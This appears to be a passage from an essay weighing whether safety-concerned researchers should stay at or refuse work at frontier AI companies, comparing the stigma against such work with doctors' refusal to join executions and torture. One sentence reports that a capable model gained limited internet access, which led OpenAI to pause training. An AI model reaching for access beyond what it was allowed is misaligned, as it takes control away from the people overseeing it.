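Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, made the fullest case for staying. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that companies should stop and worried employees should quit whatever their competitors do. Alexander would prefer a global pause but wants a fallback in case governments never agree to one. Under his fallback, companies that take alignment seriously would stay ahead of those that don't. On the brink of superintelligence, they would pause together and spend their lead, perhaps two months or six, on alignment research. If careful staff had already quit, those companies would have weaker alignment teams and might not pause at all.

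In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that humanity may well need the fallback, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also expects that reasonable calls to quit would help even the fallback.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the fallback amounts to accelerating. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he compares it with the openly nationalist argument for winning the race. He says both justify building dangerous AI quickly on the grounds that the builders are the good side. Buterin prefers principles that would still make the world better if everyone followed them. Any company in the race could use the fallback, since each can tell its staff that it is the careful one.

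These are versions of the harm-reduction argument that some doctors make for helping at executions. The argument holds only if the act would happen anyway, a careful participant reduces the harm, and taking part does not make the act easier to continue.

If one employee refused to do the work, it would in most cases go ahead anyway. Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that any post a worried researcher turns down at a frontier company will go to someone equally able who does not care about the risk of extinction. That is plausible for a popular job in alignment, but less plausible for the few people who know how to run the largest training runs. It is false if enough of them refuse together, so a joint resignation could change a lot even if resigning alone would change nothing.

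The evidence on whether careful staff reduce the harm is mixed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September after one of them gained limited internet access, so people inside a company can sometimes stop dangerous work. But Robinson worked on many launches and left convinced that the company still moved too fast. Hubinger says Anthropic is trying its best but is not clearly on track. Outsiders can't see which dangerous decisions employees prevented, so they may underestimate how much employees achieve by staying.

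The argument is weakest on whether taking part makes the work easier to continue. According to Antonin, Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety. Careful employees help create that reputation and so lend the project respectability, much as a doctor does to an execution. The reputation then attracts more talented people, including some who make the company's models more capable.

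The case for staying is therefore stronger for some jobs than for others. An alignment researcher with real authority to delay a release can reasonably claim to be reducing harm, while someone who improves pretraining at a careful company mostly helps it go faster. Mowshowitz's and Buterin's objections apply much more strongly to the pretraining job.

Halberstadt suggests that people who join AI companies should publish their red lines beforehand, so that it is harder to keep adjusting them later. If a company crosses one, several employees can resign together, which would attract far more attention than never having applied. Coxon's case supports this, since few people would have read an announcement that he had decided against a job at Anthropic. But an employee waiting for the right moment to resign may wait too long, especially if a large block of shares is due in a few months.

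### Has stigma affected hiring?

Frontier companies were recruiting very successfully before the autumn. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that two of Google's best-known researchers announced their departures in the same week in June. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, was joining OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for predicting protein structures, was going to Anthropic.

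*Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists many more people who joined Anthropic that year, including Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It also reports that Lilian Weng left her own start-up in July because of exhaustion, and that news emerged two days later that she was joining OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement. Many researchers fear this work more than any other, yet an eminent scientist could apparently take charge of it without losing standing.

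Those moves came before Coxon's resignation, so they aren't evidence of its effect. No company has published figures that would show whether applications or accepted offers have fallen since. In late November, Halberstadt still wrote that there was no shortage of talented engineers wanting to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, though that was an impression rather than a count.

The best evidence that stigma can hurt a technology company's recruitment comes from Facebook. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy misused personal data, former recruiters told CNBC that the share of graduates from top universities who accepted Facebook's job offers had fallen from about 85 percent to between 35 and 55 percent. Facebook disputed the figures. Even if they were right, the company could make more offers or make them to other people, and its workforce grew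 by about a quarter in 2019.

Prestige may currently counteract stigma, even among people who work on AI safety. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that money and status in that community favour those who cooperate with frontier companies over those who criticise them. He has heard of people applying for safety fellowships mainly as a fast route into a company. He also believes that Constellation, an office shared by many safety researchers, once penalised a group by withdrawing its access because it considered the group too hostile to the companies.

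A partial stigma could also change who joins without reducing how many do. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission. Bengio's letter is more likely to put off people who care about the mission. If they stay away and the others keep coming, the company will be just as large but less careful.

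The autumn's resignations fit that worry. Benton worked on safety and Robinson wrote safety reports, so only Coxon had been making the models more capable.

### The arithmetic of refusal

The United States has roughly a million doctors, so even a 99.9 percent refusal rate would leave about a thousand willing doctors, far more than the states need for executions. Leaving only two would require a refusal rate of about 99.9998 percent, which no profession could achieve by persuasion.

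A frontier company needs far more people from a much smaller group. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people in the world can do the most specialised work on a frontier model, and that five companies need 300 each. The companies need 1,500 people in total, so they start to run short once more than a quarter refuse. If half refuse, 1,000 people are left, and two of the five companies cannot fill their teams.

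Slowing the industry is much easier than stopping it. On the same figures, the 1,000 people left after half had refused could still fully staff three companies. More than 85 percent would have to refuse before too few remained to staff even one. The refusers would also have to come from every company, because if they all left the most careful one, they would mainly change which company was ahead.

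A shortage could still matter a great deal, because the remaining specialists are not interchangeable and new ones take time to train. In 2024 Google agreed to a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion that brought Shazeer back from his start-up, which suggests that it could not easily have replaced him.

A shortage might not last, however, because companies can offer enough money to change the minds of people who are only mildly opposed, and to attract physicists, mathematicians and engineers from other fields. Prisons pay doctors only a modest fee to take part in executions and have never been able to bid for them on this scale. A stigma against frontier work would therefore have to outweigh far more money than the stigma against executions does.

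Researchers abroad might not share the stigma. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. If a refusal slowed American companies by less than that, they would stay ahead, but a longer delay could give the lead to companies whose staff had not refused. Medicine has the World Medical Association to spread a rule among doctors in different countries, but AI research has no comparable federation.

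AI itself is probably the most serious limit on the power of stigma. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. If AI did that share of the work at all five imaginary companies, they would need 1,110 specialists instead of 1,500, and could lose about 45 percent of the total before running short. The table continues the calculation.

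| Share of the research done by AI | Specialists the five companies need | Refusal rate at which they start to run short |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 25% |
| 26% | 1,110 | about 45% |
| 50% | 750 | about 63% |
| 90% | 150 | about 93% |

This is too simple in at least one way. People supervised the work that Claude led, so it did not replace 26 percent of the staff, and a company may use AI to do more research instead of employing fewer people. The trend would still make refusing to work a weaker way to restrain the companies. In the bottom row of the table, AI researchers would be nearly as easy to replace as doctors who take part in executions. A mass refusal would therefore achieve more now than in a few years, but the disapproval that might produce one has barely begun.

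The few people still supervising the AI systems would have unusual power for a time, because a company that relied on 30 supervisors could not easily lose 20 of them. But the company could respond by removing the supervision, which is what a professional rule would most need to forbid.

### Executions, torture and frontier AI compared

Stigma has two advantages in restraining AI research that it lacks with executions: the work needs more people, and their colleagues can identify them more easily. However, it is less clear what act the stigma should attach to. Governments have supported executions, torture and AI research, but they have usually hidden torture and sometimes punished it later, whereas they openly compete to lead in AI.

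| | Executions | Torture | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the act | High. There is a warrant and a date, and the AMA lists the forbidden tasks. | Fairly high, though governments dispute the definition and doctors may say they were only treating prisoners. | Low. Engineers may not know what a training run will produce. |
| Number of people needed | One or two doctors. | A few health professionals at each prison. | Hundreds of specialists at each company, and perhaps fewer as AI does more of the research. |
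| Visibility | The execution is public, but secrecy laws often hide who took part. | Usually secret until a government falls, documents leak or an inquiry reports. | Companies and many researchers are known, but unreleased models and methods are secret. |
| Substitutes | Paramedics, nurses, and methods that need less medical skill. | Psychologists in place of psychiatrists, or interrogators working alone. | Recruits from other fields, foreign companies, and AI systems. |
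| The state's attitude | Orders the act and often protects those who help. | Orders or tolerates it while usually denying it, and occasionally punishes it after a change of government. | Mostly encourages the work for economic and military reasons, while regulating some of its risks. |
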